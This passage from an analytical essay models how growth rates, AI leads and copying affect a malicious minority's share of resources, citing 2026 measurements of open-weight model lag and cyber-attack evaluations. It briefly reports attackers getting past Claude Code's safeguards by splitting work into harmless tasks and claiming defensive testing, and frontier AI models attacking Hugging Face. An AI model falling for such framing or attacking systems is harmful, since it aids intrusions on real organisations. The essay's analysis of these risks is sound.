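A four-month lead gives the safe side a 1.33-fold advantage one year before T, a 2-fold advantage four months before T, and about a 34-fold advantage 0.01 years (about 3.7 days) before T. The advantage increases even though the lead stays at four months, because the safe side grows far more in the last four months before T than in any earlier four-month period.

Growth that levels off instead shrinks the advantage of a lead over time. It is commonly modeled with a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and flattens as it approaches a ceiling. With early growth of 20% a year, a one-year lead multiplies the safe side's relative size by 1.22 at first, by 1.11 when the safe side is halfway to the ceiling, and by 1.03 ten years after that. The malicious side can catch up because it keeps growing after the safe side has almost stopped.

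| Growth path | Time lead | Advantage early on | Advantage later | Malicious share, early and later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 20% a year | One year | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.82%, then 0.82% |
| Hyperbolic | Four months | 1.33 (a year before T) | 34 (a hundredth of a year before T) | 0.75%, then 0.03% |
| Levelling off, 20% a year at first | One year | 1.22 | Close to 1 | 0.82%, then close to 1% |

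### When a larger bloc grows faster

In the hyperbolic case above, both sides accelerate on the same schedule, a few months apart. Alternatively, each side's growth could depend on its own size. Tom Davidson uses this assumption in his essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) to ask whether the country that leads in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output.

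The argument begins with artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which here includes robots that can do physical work. Today a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI it could, because it could build them. More output would buy more labour, which would produce more output and discover better technology. For a bloc that neither trades with others nor copies them, the essay describes this with a hyperbolic equation:

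Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Y₀ is the bloc's starting output and k is a constant that is the same for every bloc. The growth rate at any moment is k times the bloc's current output, so a bloc twice as large grows at twice the rate. Turning the equation upside down makes it easier to use:

1/Y(t) = 1/Y₀ − kt

The reciprocal of every bloc's output falls by the same amount each year. Suppose the safe majority is a bloc of 99 units and the malicious minority is a separate bloc of 1 unit. When the safe bloc has grown a hundredfold, to 9,900 units, its reciprocal has fallen by 0.01, from 1/99 to 1/9,900. The malicious bloc's reciprocal has also fallen by 0.01, from 1 to 0.99, so that bloc has grown to about 1.01 units. The malicious share has fallen from 1% to about 0.01%, although neither side used its resources more efficiently. In the running example, the malicious share is 0.63% after the safe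 side grows a hundredfold.

This happens because, in the equation, the larger bloc grows much faster from the start. If the safe bloc begins at 20% a year, the malicious bloc, which is 99 times smaller, begins at about 0.2%. The safe bloc's formula reaches infinity after 5 years and the malicious bloc's after 495, a gap of 490 years. To reach infinity first, the minority would have to be more than 99 times better at turning output into growth.

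Growth rates probably don't rise in proportion to size, but a much weaker effect would still matter. If a bloc's growth rate rises with the tenth root of its size, doubling its size raises the rate by only 7%. Even then, the malicious share falls to 0.14% by the time the safe bloc has grown a hundredfold. A mild benefit of scale therefore reduces the malicious share more than the 2-point gap does, provided that the two sides are separate blocs.

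### Why growth can't stay hyperbolic

A hyperbolic formula predicts infinite output on a particular date. No economy can produce that, so the formula must fail before then. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) explains one reason for this in the case of AI research. AI improves in rounds, with each system helping to build its successor. Each round takes some time, which he calls the *generation time*.

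If each round of AI improvement adds a finite amount, growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds fit before then, so the rounds must keep getting shorter. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985, in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they keep doubling. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and all of them together take four years. But if rounds have any minimum length, even one second, growth can't reach infinity by a fixed date, however large each improvement is. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. Training a new model takes months, and developing a successor to today's chip-making machines could take decades.

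Economists often write the speed of progress as a power of the level already reached. With that formula, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity in a finite time, but Ord shows that other formulas let growth keep speeding up forever without doing so. In one of his examples, some measure of AI ability grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. If that pattern continues, the measure grows as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. A four-month lead then puts the safe side ahead by a factor of 2.2 after four months, 55 after a year and about 6,600 after two years. The safe side's time lead can therefore become very valuable even if growth never reaches infinity.

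Ord expects progress to start out exponential, at the speed of human researchers, and then accelerate as AI takes over research and the generation time falls. Once the generation time reaches its minimum, he expects growth to become exponential again at a much higher rate, then level off as AI approaches some ceiling. That ceiling could come from the laws of physics or, much earlier, from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data.

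The advantage from a four-month lead would rise and then disappear along this path. When resources grow at 20% a year at the start, the lead multiplies the majority's resources relative to the minority's by 1.07. When they double every month at the peak, the factor is 16. Once both sides have reached the same ceiling, the lead gives no advantage. The share of a minority that would otherwise hold 1% goes from 0.94% to 0.06% and back to 1%, unless somebody uses the period in between to change who owns what.

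### From rival countries to a hidden minority

One of Forethought's objections to the claim that the largest country would outgrow the rest is that countries that trade freely grow as one economy, at a rate determined by their combined size. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the countries that produce the other three quarters could form a bloc and outgrow it. A country or alliance therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

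According to the essay, that is achievable. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a comparable rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

Another objection is that no country is self-sufficient. Making advanced chips requires machines and materials from many countries, and a country that suddenly stopped trading would have to reinvent much of that supply chain. The essay's example is a threefold fall in output. If the economy doubles every year, it would make up even that loss in less than two years. A leading country could also withdraw gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

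Members of a successful alliance could later turn on each other. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of world output. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. After seven rounds, only two people would be left. Anyone who might lose in a later round has a reason to oppose the first one. The essay replies that the members might share an ideology, use AI to make binding promises, or belong to one country whose government can stop a faction from splitting off. They might also accept the risk, as people who stage coups do.

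The essay treats copying as the most serious objection, since laggards can adopt technology that the leader had to invent. The speed of copying affects the size of the time lead rather than the growth curve.

In some ways the argument applies better to a safe majority than to a country. The majority already holds 99% of resources, far more than the half it needs. It would lose very little by refusing to trade with the other 1%, whereas a small group that had to make its own chips would probably never make any.

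However, most of the malicious minority consists of people and AI systems scattered through the same economy as everyone else, not a separate bloc. They buy from the same suppliers, invest in the same companies and rent the same AI. If the economy grows a hundredfold and a secret terrorist has his savings in a fund that tracks it, his savings grow a hundredfold too. Everyone who trades with the majority benefits from its size, so the malicious share stays at 1%.

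Size therefore reduces only the share held by people the majority excludes, and the majority must identify them before it can exclude them. If nobody suspects half of the minority, as in the earlier example of known outlaws and hidden investors, the malicious share can't fall below about 0.5%, however much the main economy grows. So the huge fall in the malicious share under this model depends on identifying malicious people, which the original argument was meant to avoid.

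A territory that terrorists control, or a population of rogue AI systems that repair and power their own machines, would be closer to a separate bloc. Size would then matter as it does in the equation, at least until the group found trading partners.

The objection about splitting also applies here. A majority able to shut people out of a rapidly growing economy has a powerful weapon, which a faction within it could use against political opponents. If the faction did this to seize power illegitimately, its resources would count as malicious from the moment it adopted that aim. The malicious share could then jump from 1% to 30%, rising much faster than growth reduces it.

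Accelerating growth can also help a small actor directly. Forethought describes how a single company might outgrow everyone else. The company first gains a temporary monopoly on the most advanced AI, then acquires $1 trillion of physical capital, against about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. It has nine months before others catch up. If its machines can double their own number every month, it ends up with $512 trillion.

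Davidson originally thought such speed unlikely, estimating that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI. He later wrote that the relevant AI would be far more capable than AGI, which made the scenario more plausible. A malicious minority with 1% of resources would need fewer than seven doublings to match a majority that stood still. So a small group that enters the fast phase alone can overtake a majority that would have outgrown it if both had entered at the same time.

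### A cap on total growth

The running example needs so many doublings that growth may reach a limit before the process has achieved much. Forethought notes that less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If energy is the main limit, capturing all of the Sun's energy could increase output about a billionfold, which is 30 doublings.

With a relative growth gap of one tenth, the malicious side's odds fall by a factor equal to the tenth root of the safe side's total growth. The cap limits that growth to a factor of a billion, whose tenth root is 7.9. The odds therefore fall about eightfold, from 1 to 99 to about 1 to 790, and the malicious side's share ends at 0.13%. At 20% a year, the safe side takes 104 years to reach the cap. The tenfold fall calculated earlier would need ten times as much growth as the cap allows.

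Other gaps give very different results under the same cap. With a relative gap of 1%, the odds fall by less than a fifth, and with a gap of 50%, they fall about 32,000-fold. If the safe side is a separate bloc whose growth rate is proportional to its size, the malicious share falls to around one part in a hundred billion, because the malicious bloc barely grows and its share falls almost in proportion to the safe side's growth.

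The outcome at the cap depends on what causes the cap. If the cause is technology, so that each unit of starting resources can grow a billionfold and no further, the safe side reaches the cap first and stops growing. The malicious side keeps growing at 18% a year and closes the eightfold difference in under 12 years. Its share returns to 1%, so the safe side gains no lasting advantage from a century of faster growth. If the cause is a fixed stock of resources, such as sunlight, the shares each side holds when the whole stock has been claimed could last indefinitely.

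Space is the most important example. According to Forethought, a country that produces 90% of world output because of a technological lead would eventually lose that lead as other countries reached the same technological limits. If it first claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, it could stay dominant after the others caught up. A claim no larger than its share of output would be enough, provided it made the claim while that share was temporarily high.

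In the example with a four-month lead, the minority's share falls to 0.06% when the economy is doubling every month, and returns to 1% when growth stops. If the owners of the economy divide the solar system at the peak of growth, in proportion to what they then hold, the minority's share of it is fixed at 0.06% instead of 1%. This is the clearest case in which a short lead could permanently reduce the malicious share, but it requires the owners to be able to settle and defend space when growth peaks.

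Neither requirement is safe to assume. Forethought leaves open whether claiming space resources might be a winner-takes-all contest, in which a country with 60% of output could claim more than 90%. In such a contest, a small group that launched first might claim far more than its share, which could make its lead permanent, as it could for the majority. Later discoveries are less likely to upset the division. Ord observes that growth beyond the solar system would be slow, because the reachable volume grows only with the cube of time.

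### The historical case for faster growth

The answer therefore depends a fair amount on whether growth will accelerate. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, made the best-known case that it might. He defined explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. At 30% a year, the world economy would become about 700 times larger in 25 years.

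Output per person in the richest countries has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, with no sign of acceleration. Over longer periods, however, growth has sped up. In the data Davidson used, the growth of world output first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. A simple curve fitted to these data reaches infinite output by 2047.

Davidson didn't expect that to happen, but he thought the pattern had a plausible cause. For most of history, more output allowed more people to survive, more people had more ideas, and those ideas increased output. This loop broke around 1880, when people in rich countries began to have fewer children as they became richer. AI that can replace human workers and researchers would restore it, because more output could again be used to create more minds.

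He concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was plausible but far from certain, and that stagnation was plausible too. The historical evidence can't settle the question, because data from before the nineteenth century are poor and may reflect one big jump during the industrial revolution rather than a long, smooth acceleration. Such a jump would suggest that growth can change, but it wouldn't favour a hyperbolic curve.

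Most economists have been sceptical. In the survey of growth forecasts to 2100 that Davidson discusses, every expert thought it at least 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year. He notes that the experts rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 and weren't asked about advanced AI. The economist Wim Naudé considered the claims about explosive growth made by Davidson and, in 2023, by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, and concluded that it was not imminent.

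Much of the scepticism comes from bottlenecks. Machines have made farming so productive that food is cheap, and farming has shrunk from about half of the American economy to a couple of per cent, so further progress in farming adds little to total output. The economy comes to consist mostly of whatever is still hard to improve. AI could run into the same problem. Self-driving cars, for instance, would save the cost of drivers but wouldn't get passengers across town any faster.

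The main reply is that AGI differs from earlier machines because it could do nearly every task, including the research needed to remove bottlenecks. Trammell and Korinek find that full automation of production, in which machines can build more machines, would greatly raise the growth rate in a wide range of economic models, though automating research alone might not. But growth could become faster without continuing to accelerate. If world growth jumped from 3% to 30% a year and stayed there, a one-year lead would amount to a factor of 1.35 instead of 1.03, and that factor would stay constant.

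### The newest measurements

Since 2021, attention has moved to AI research itself, where acceleration might start sooner than in the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) derives a general condition for explosive growth. Better technology makes research more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these two loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple simulation based on recent trends, full automation of software research and 5% automation of research elsewhere produce infinite growth within six years. That date depends on equations of the type Ord criticised, so it is better evidence of rapid acceleration within the model than of where growth would end.

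*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers software research after full automation. Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. If r, the return to research effort, is above 1, each improvement expands the AI workforce enough to speed up the next one, and if it is below 1, progress fades. Earlier estimates of r for three areas of AI research were between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

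Several things could hinder a software explosion. Researchers need computing power for experiments, and if larger models need proportionally larger experiments, the limited data available suggest that an explosion is impossible. Training data may run short, some tasks may be hard to automate, and training runs take months. The estimates of r are also very uncertain. Chan and colleagues judge that productivity gains from AI aren't yet large enough for an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching that level.

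In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) roughly estimate that level. They ask when AI progress would accelerate by itself, with no growth in human researchers or computing power. This depends on how much an improvement in algorithms speeds up further improvements. If a 1% improvement raises the rate of discovery by less than 1%, progress slows down. If it raises the rate by exactly 1%, progress is exponential, and if by more, progress accelerates. These cases correspond roughly to the three growth models above, although progress that slows down need not have a ceiling.

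To estimate the strength of the loop, the paper multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (effect of AI ability on research effort) × (effect of better algorithms on AI ability)

Progress accelerates if the product exceeds 1. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and estimate the last quantity at 6.5. For progress to accelerate, the middle quantity must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index must increase research effort by more than about 15%.

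Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual increase at about 9% per point. Anthropic's best models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, and its staff reported that AI had made them four times as productive, which is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the loop appears too weak at present to sustain acceleration, though they also think it has been getting stronger.

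Small changes in the inputs could reverse that conclusion. In one estimate the paper cites, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold. Changing only that input lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. But if AI has only doubled productivity, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain per point is about 4%. The calculation also omits the extra computing power that AI companies buy as their revenue grows. A better measurement today couldn't settle the long-run question either. Ord shows that we can't tell from a limited period of data whether a process will eventually explode, because the relationship may change later.

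The malicious share also depends on what accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues think AI might become much better at improving algorithms, which are easy to test, without becoming much better at most other work. Suppose a four-month lead gives the safe side a 16-fold advantage in AI labour and none in other resources, and AI labour makes up a tenth of the safe side's total. A minority that would otherwise hold 1% of everything then holds about 0.06% of AI labour but still 0.91% of all resources.

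## How large the lead is and how fast it is copied

The growth examples use a four-month lead, roughly how far the best downloadable AI models trailed the best commercial ones in early 2026. A malicious group can download these models without permission, so it never has to be further behind than they are. Whether such a lead keeps reducing the malicious share depends on *diffusion*, the spread of a capability from its developers to others by publication, sale, copying or theft.

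### From a growth gap to a fixed distance

Copying a technique is usually quicker than inventing it, and a follower who is far behind has more to copy. The simplest model of this has one leader and one follower. The leader's capability A grows at a rate g. Each year the follower, whose capability is B, closes a fraction c of the distance between them:

dA/dt = g × A

dB/dt = c × (A − B)

The follower's level relative to the leader's is x = B/A, and it changes at the rate:

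dx/dt = c − (c + g) × x

The follower gains on the leader when x is small, because there is plenty to copy, and falls further behind when x is close to 1, because there is little left to copy. The ratio x therefore settles at c/(c + g). From then on both grow at rate g, and the follower stays behind by the same proportion.

Suppose the frontier, meaning the best AI at any given time, doubles in capability every year, and the follower is four months behind. The follower is then where the leader was a third of a year ago, at 2^(−1/3), or about 79% of the leader's level. In the model this requires a c of about 2.7 a year. (A continuous rate can be greater than 1. This one means that if the leader stood still, the follower would close a fifth of the remaining distance every month and 93% of it in a year.)

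If each unit of the malicious side's resources does 79% as much work as a unit of the safe side's, a minority that would otherwise hold 1% effectively holds 0.80%, and its share stays constant. In the running example, the malicious share also falls to 0.80% after about eleven and a half years, but it then keeps falling.

Copying can be far slower than this and still stop the fall. Suppose the whole 2-point growth gap in the running example comes from better technology, and the malicious side copies in addition to growing 18% a year on its own. The same algebra gives a long-run level of c/(c + growth gap).

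| Copying rate c, per year | Malicious side's long-run level, relative to the safe side and per starting unit | Malicious share in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | Falls towards zero | Falls towards zero |
| 1% | 33% | 0.34% |
| 5% | 71% | 0.72% |
| 20% | 91% | 0.91% |
| 270% | 99% | 0.99% |

A malicious minority that closes only a twentieth of the majority's AI lead each year permanently keeps nearly three quarters of its share. Doubling the growth gap from 2 to 4 percentage points would still leave it with a final share of 0.56%, down from 0.72%.

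If growth speeds up, the gap between the leader's and follower's levels widens, but by how much depends on whether copying speeds up too. Suppose the frontier doubles every three months instead of every year. If c stays at 2.7, the follower drops from 79% of the leader's level to 49%, and its lag shrinks from four months to about three. If the lag stays at four months, the follower drops to 40%.

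### Reading a lead off test scores

A lead can be measured as the time since the leader was as good as the follower is now, or as the gap between their test scores on a single day. In May 2026, Epoch AI used both measures to compare closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with *open-weight* models, whose parameters (the learned numbers that determine what a model does) anyone can download. It scored the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

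Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the frontier model wasn't significantly better. Because scores are uncertain, Epoch AI resampled the test results many times and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the samples. This rule is generous to open models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required the open model's best-estimate score to be higher.

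Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April, shows why the rule matters. It scored 151.6, above GPT-5 from August 2025 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro from November 2025 (153.5). The uncertainty around each score is several points wide, so K2.6 could plausibly have matched either model.

The average score gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Points aren't percentages, so converting them into productive capability takes another assumption. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point raises research effort by about 9%. At that rate, 8 points amount to a factor of two, which puts the follower at 50% of the leader. If each point adds only 4%, the follower is at 73%. The 79% in the worked case therefore depends on the assumption of yearly doubling and may be too high.

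Epoch AI gives two reasons why its estimate may understate the gap. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more for public tests. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best ones.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) illustrates the first of these problems. CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and GLM-5.2 is an open-weight Chinese model released in June 2026. Its developer placed its coding ability between that of two recent Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. When CAISI tested the models on a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and Opus 4.8 scored 87%. On a private test of rewriting a program in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse on this test than even the older Opus 4.6. CAISI judged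 GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

### The lead in computer attacks

The abilities a malicious group would use matter more here than general ability. The best data is on hacking, which testers can measure safely on simulated networks. Britain's AI Security Institute has tracked this ability in frontier models since 2023, and published its first comparison of open and closed models in July 2026.

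AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months before it, at all four levels of difficulty. In the second, the AI must attack simulated networks from start to finish. One of these attacks, on a company with about 20 machines, has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before it.

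Open models lagged by four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open models released from January to September 2025. It didn't try hard to get the best performance out of the open models, so the measured lag may be slightly too long. The simulated networks also have no defenders, and AISI treats them as weaker evidence because there are only a few.

The trend may not continue. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and AISI couldn't say whether open models would repeat them. Later evidence suggests that open models have been slower to do so. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by Epoch AI in October, puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Epoch's cyber index combines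 about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model turns a software flaw into a working attack.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lag in months | Follower's level if the frontier doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best open and closed models, January to May 2026 | 4 (6 on the stricter rule) | 79% (71%) |
| CAISI, general ability | GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.2 | 6 | 71% |
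| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 | 4 | 79% |
| AISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 or 4.5 | 4 to 7 | 67% to 79% |
| Barry, cyber | GLM-5.3 and the earlier closed frontier | 6 to 7 | 67% to 71% |

A lead of a few months can also mean having an ability that the follower lacks. The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's next model, in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, when the models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser, the leading American models gained full control in 20 cases and Kimi K3 in none. On the 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. That one success would matter more than the average to a group that can try many times and needs to succeed only once.

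### Same model, fewer machines

A malicious group with an open-weight model has a good AI worker, but its chips and money limit how many copies it can run. If the safe side has 99 times as many chips of the same quality, it can run about 99 times as many workers. How quickly the group copies the safe side's models affects what each of its workers can do, but not this ratio.

Low prices partly make up for having less money. In AISI's tests, one long attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open Chinese model. A thousand dollars therefore bought about 12 attempts with Opus 4.6 or 840 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as an older, mid-range Claude model, and extra attempts don't help if they all fail at the same step.

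Having weaker AI could also hurt the malicious group more than the catch-up model implies. That model treats weaker AI as a fixed discount on what each unit of resources can do. If weaker AI also reduces the return on everything the group reinvests, the group grows more slowly for as long as it lags. If the safe side's return is 20% and the group earns 79% of that, the group would grow at about 16% a year, and its odds would fall tenfold in 56 years. The group can avoid this by investing in ordinary companies that use the best AI, as long as nobody suspects what the money is for. Its share stops falling only if it can invest this way or if it copies everything its returns depend on.

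### Customers of the frontier

Someone who wants to misuse the best available AI doesn't need to copy it, because the developer sells access. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about thirty organisations, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers divided the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. They weren't necessarily part of the malicious minority, but a group planning a massacre or a coup could use the same method. Such a customer lags only behind whatever the developer hasn't released.

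AISI points out that the developer of a closed model, which users can only rent, can monitor its use, ban users, improve its safeguards and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this to a downloaded copy, because whoever has the copy can run it privately and remove its safeguards. A malicious group therefore chooses between renting the best AI under observation and running slightly older AI in private. If half of a minority that would otherwise hold 1% rents undetected and the other half uses open models that are four months behind, the minority effectively holds 0.90%.

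An AI system that pursues harmful ends inside a leading company may even be ahead of the AI available to the public. In July 2026, frontier models from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used open models in its defence. One of them was GLM-5.2, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face therefore relied on a model that trailed the attacker's.

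### Why cheaper computing helps both sides

Followers can also gain access to a capability without copying it, because training a model of any given quality keeps getting cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of a program that sorts photographs into categories with 93% accuracy. Training one cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, because chips did more computation per dollar and better algorithms needed less computation.

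Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys better performance each year, which also helps those with large budgets. They write performance as p = f(i), where i is the money invested in computing and f rises over time. This rise helps everybody, but whoever invests most still gets the best model.

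Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on training, a malicious group spends $10 million, and each dollar buys four times as much effective training as it did the year before. The group can match the leader's current model after three years and four months. By then the leader, on the same budget, has 100 times as much effective training as it started with. The group stays three years and four months behind even if it steals and invents nothing, so cheaper training keeps the lag fixed, just as copying does.

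Real leaders don't keep their budgets fixed. Pilz and colleagues note that large investors have raised their spending faster than everyone else and may keep their best algorithms to themselves, both of which widen the lead. Publishing a model's parameters narrows it, because followers then don't have to pay for training. This is why the measured lag is months, while the group in the example would need years. The lag depends mainly on what companies in the safe majority decide to publish.

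Matching an AI system's capabilities also seems to take less computation than reaching them first. Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, while GPT-5, released five and a half months earlier, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh as much computation to train as GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

The leader's advantage shrinks when performance on a task has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one adds almost nothing. Some harmful tasks may be similar. Once a model can write a convincing fraudulent email, a much better model on the safe side might help filter the email out but wouldn't make it less convincing. Pilz and colleagues expect dangerous abilities to appear first among the largest investors and then spread, which gives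 society time to prepare. They warn that in some fields, including biotechnology, a better model may be little help against an attack.

### What now runs on a laptop

The access effect has gone furthest with small models. Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, used test results for more than 5,000 open models to find how large a model must be to reach a given average score on six standard tests. For a score of 35%, the size needed fell about tenfold in a year. The best score in the data was 52%, so these were far from the strongest models of 2026, and developers may have tuned some of them for the tests. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a similar finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year.

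Puri then estimated the computing needed for several kinds of harm, including disinformation, voice-cloning fraud and faked images. He based their scale on real incidents, such as the automated campaign around the Brexit referendum. Ten V100s, an older data-centre chip, would provide more computing than his upper estimate for any campaign he studied, and would cost a few thousand dollars second-hand. He assumed models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, and he acknowledges that nobody has fully shown such models are good enough for all these campaigns.

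People outside the malicious minority would run most of these campaigns, but the campaigns show how little hardware a group needs once a small model can do the task. If the frontier doubles every year, a group that is limited to consumer hardware and a year behind is at 50% of the leader's level, while a group that can run the large open models is at 67% to 79%.

### Can a leader keep its secrets?

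Copying is also a problem, on a larger scale, for the argument that a country could outgrow the world through accelerating growth. Forethought points to Japan and China, which grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century by adopting technology developed elsewhere. In AI, OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 included a graph of how performance rose with computing power, and the announcement made similar models much easier to build. Customers can train their own models on the answers of a leader's model. Spies and hackers are hard to stop, and anyone who buys a robot can take it apart to see how it works.

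Trade would spread the technology even if nobody stole anything. If an American company develops AGI, it will have vast amounts of mental labour to sell, while most of the world's factories and workers are in other countries. Forethought describes American AI showing German workers how to build advanced robots in German factories. Both sides would profit, but the robots would then be in Germany, where they could build more. Competing AI companies would be eager to make such deals, and a government that blocked them would make its own economy poorer. Davidson thinks a leading country could outgrow the rest only through a large, coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading, and this is the part of the argument he is least sure about.

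Secrets might leak less once AI has replaced human researchers. Much of what one laboratory knows about another comes from people who change jobs, talk to friends or publish papers. AIs doing the research would do none of these unless someone let them, and far fewer humans would need to know how the latest model works. If 100 people know a secret and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that it leaks that year is 63%. With five people, the chance is 5%.

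This would slow the spread of methods, but it would make a theft more damaging. Someone who poaches a human researcher gets one person's knowledge, while someone who steals the parameters of an AI researcher gets the whole research staff and can run as many copies as he has chips for. It also wouldn't stop *distillation*, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. Distilled models can have gaps where the better model refuses to answer, and The Decoder suggests that this may be why Kimi K3 is so weak at writing exploits. On balance, the reply seems stronger for techniques used only inside a company than for anything the company sells.

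### The price of keeping a lead

The most direct protection is *weight security*, which means preventing the theft of a model's parameters, or weights. A company can keep the weights on a few guarded machines, limit how much data can leave those machines and restrict which employees have access. These measures hinder ordinary research, and they do nothing about models whose developers publish the weights or about customers who rent models.

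Suppose strict security and an end to publishing near-frontier models lengthened the lag from four months to eight, but slowed the frontier from one doubling a year to 0.95. The follower would drop from 79% of the leader's level to 64%, and a malicious share of 0.80% would fall to 0.65%. After ten years the safe side's AI would be 29% less capable than it could have been. The malicious side's AI would be less capable too, because it would have less to copy. The slowdown becomes a serious handicap only if some leading companies accept it and their rivals don't.

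Chip controls reduce the number of AI workers a follower can run and make it harder to train large models from scratch. American export controls on advanced chips already do this to some countries, and Forethought thinks the most likely way for one bloc to outgrow another is for the United States and its allies to extend them. Chip controls are poorly suited to stopping a small minority scattered through the economy. Puri found that common business and research uses of AI, such as predicting protein structures, take more computing than any of the harmful campaigns he studied, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop much legitimate work.

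Chip controls reduce the safe side's sales and cause disputes with its trading partners. If this lowers its growth by 0.2 percentage points a year, the controls are worthwhile only if they slow the malicious side's growth by more than 0.2 points on average. If only a tenth of malicious resources are in places the controls reach, growth there must fall by more than 2 points a year.

Developers can also use the lead before it disappears by giving defenders the newest abilities first. In 2026 they already offered cyber capabilities at two levels. CAISI tested Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with safeguards switched off, while the public versions kept them on. AISI describes the lag of open models as time for defenders with access to the best closed systems to prepare. These defenders can find and fix flaws in their software before everyone else has an AI that can find the same flaws.

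Holding back a whole model in this way would almost eliminate the safe majority's general lead. If defenders with 5% of the safe side's resources get the model at once and everyone else waits four months, the average safe unit falls to about 80% of the frontier. A malicious group using open models four months behind is at 79%, so its share returns to 0.99%. Restricting only the cyber abilities avoids most of this loss, but it inconveniences security researchers who aren't on the list.

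Publishing a repair can also reveal the flaw to attackers. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. Defenders therefore need part of the preparation time to get repairs to users, and whether they can do so quickly enough is a separate question.

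The preparation time that early access provides ends when someone publishes an equally good open model, so the companies that grant the access don't control how long it lasts. Nobody can recall an open model once it is published. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed frontier models but so far excludes open ones.

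## What happens when today's AI becomes obsolete

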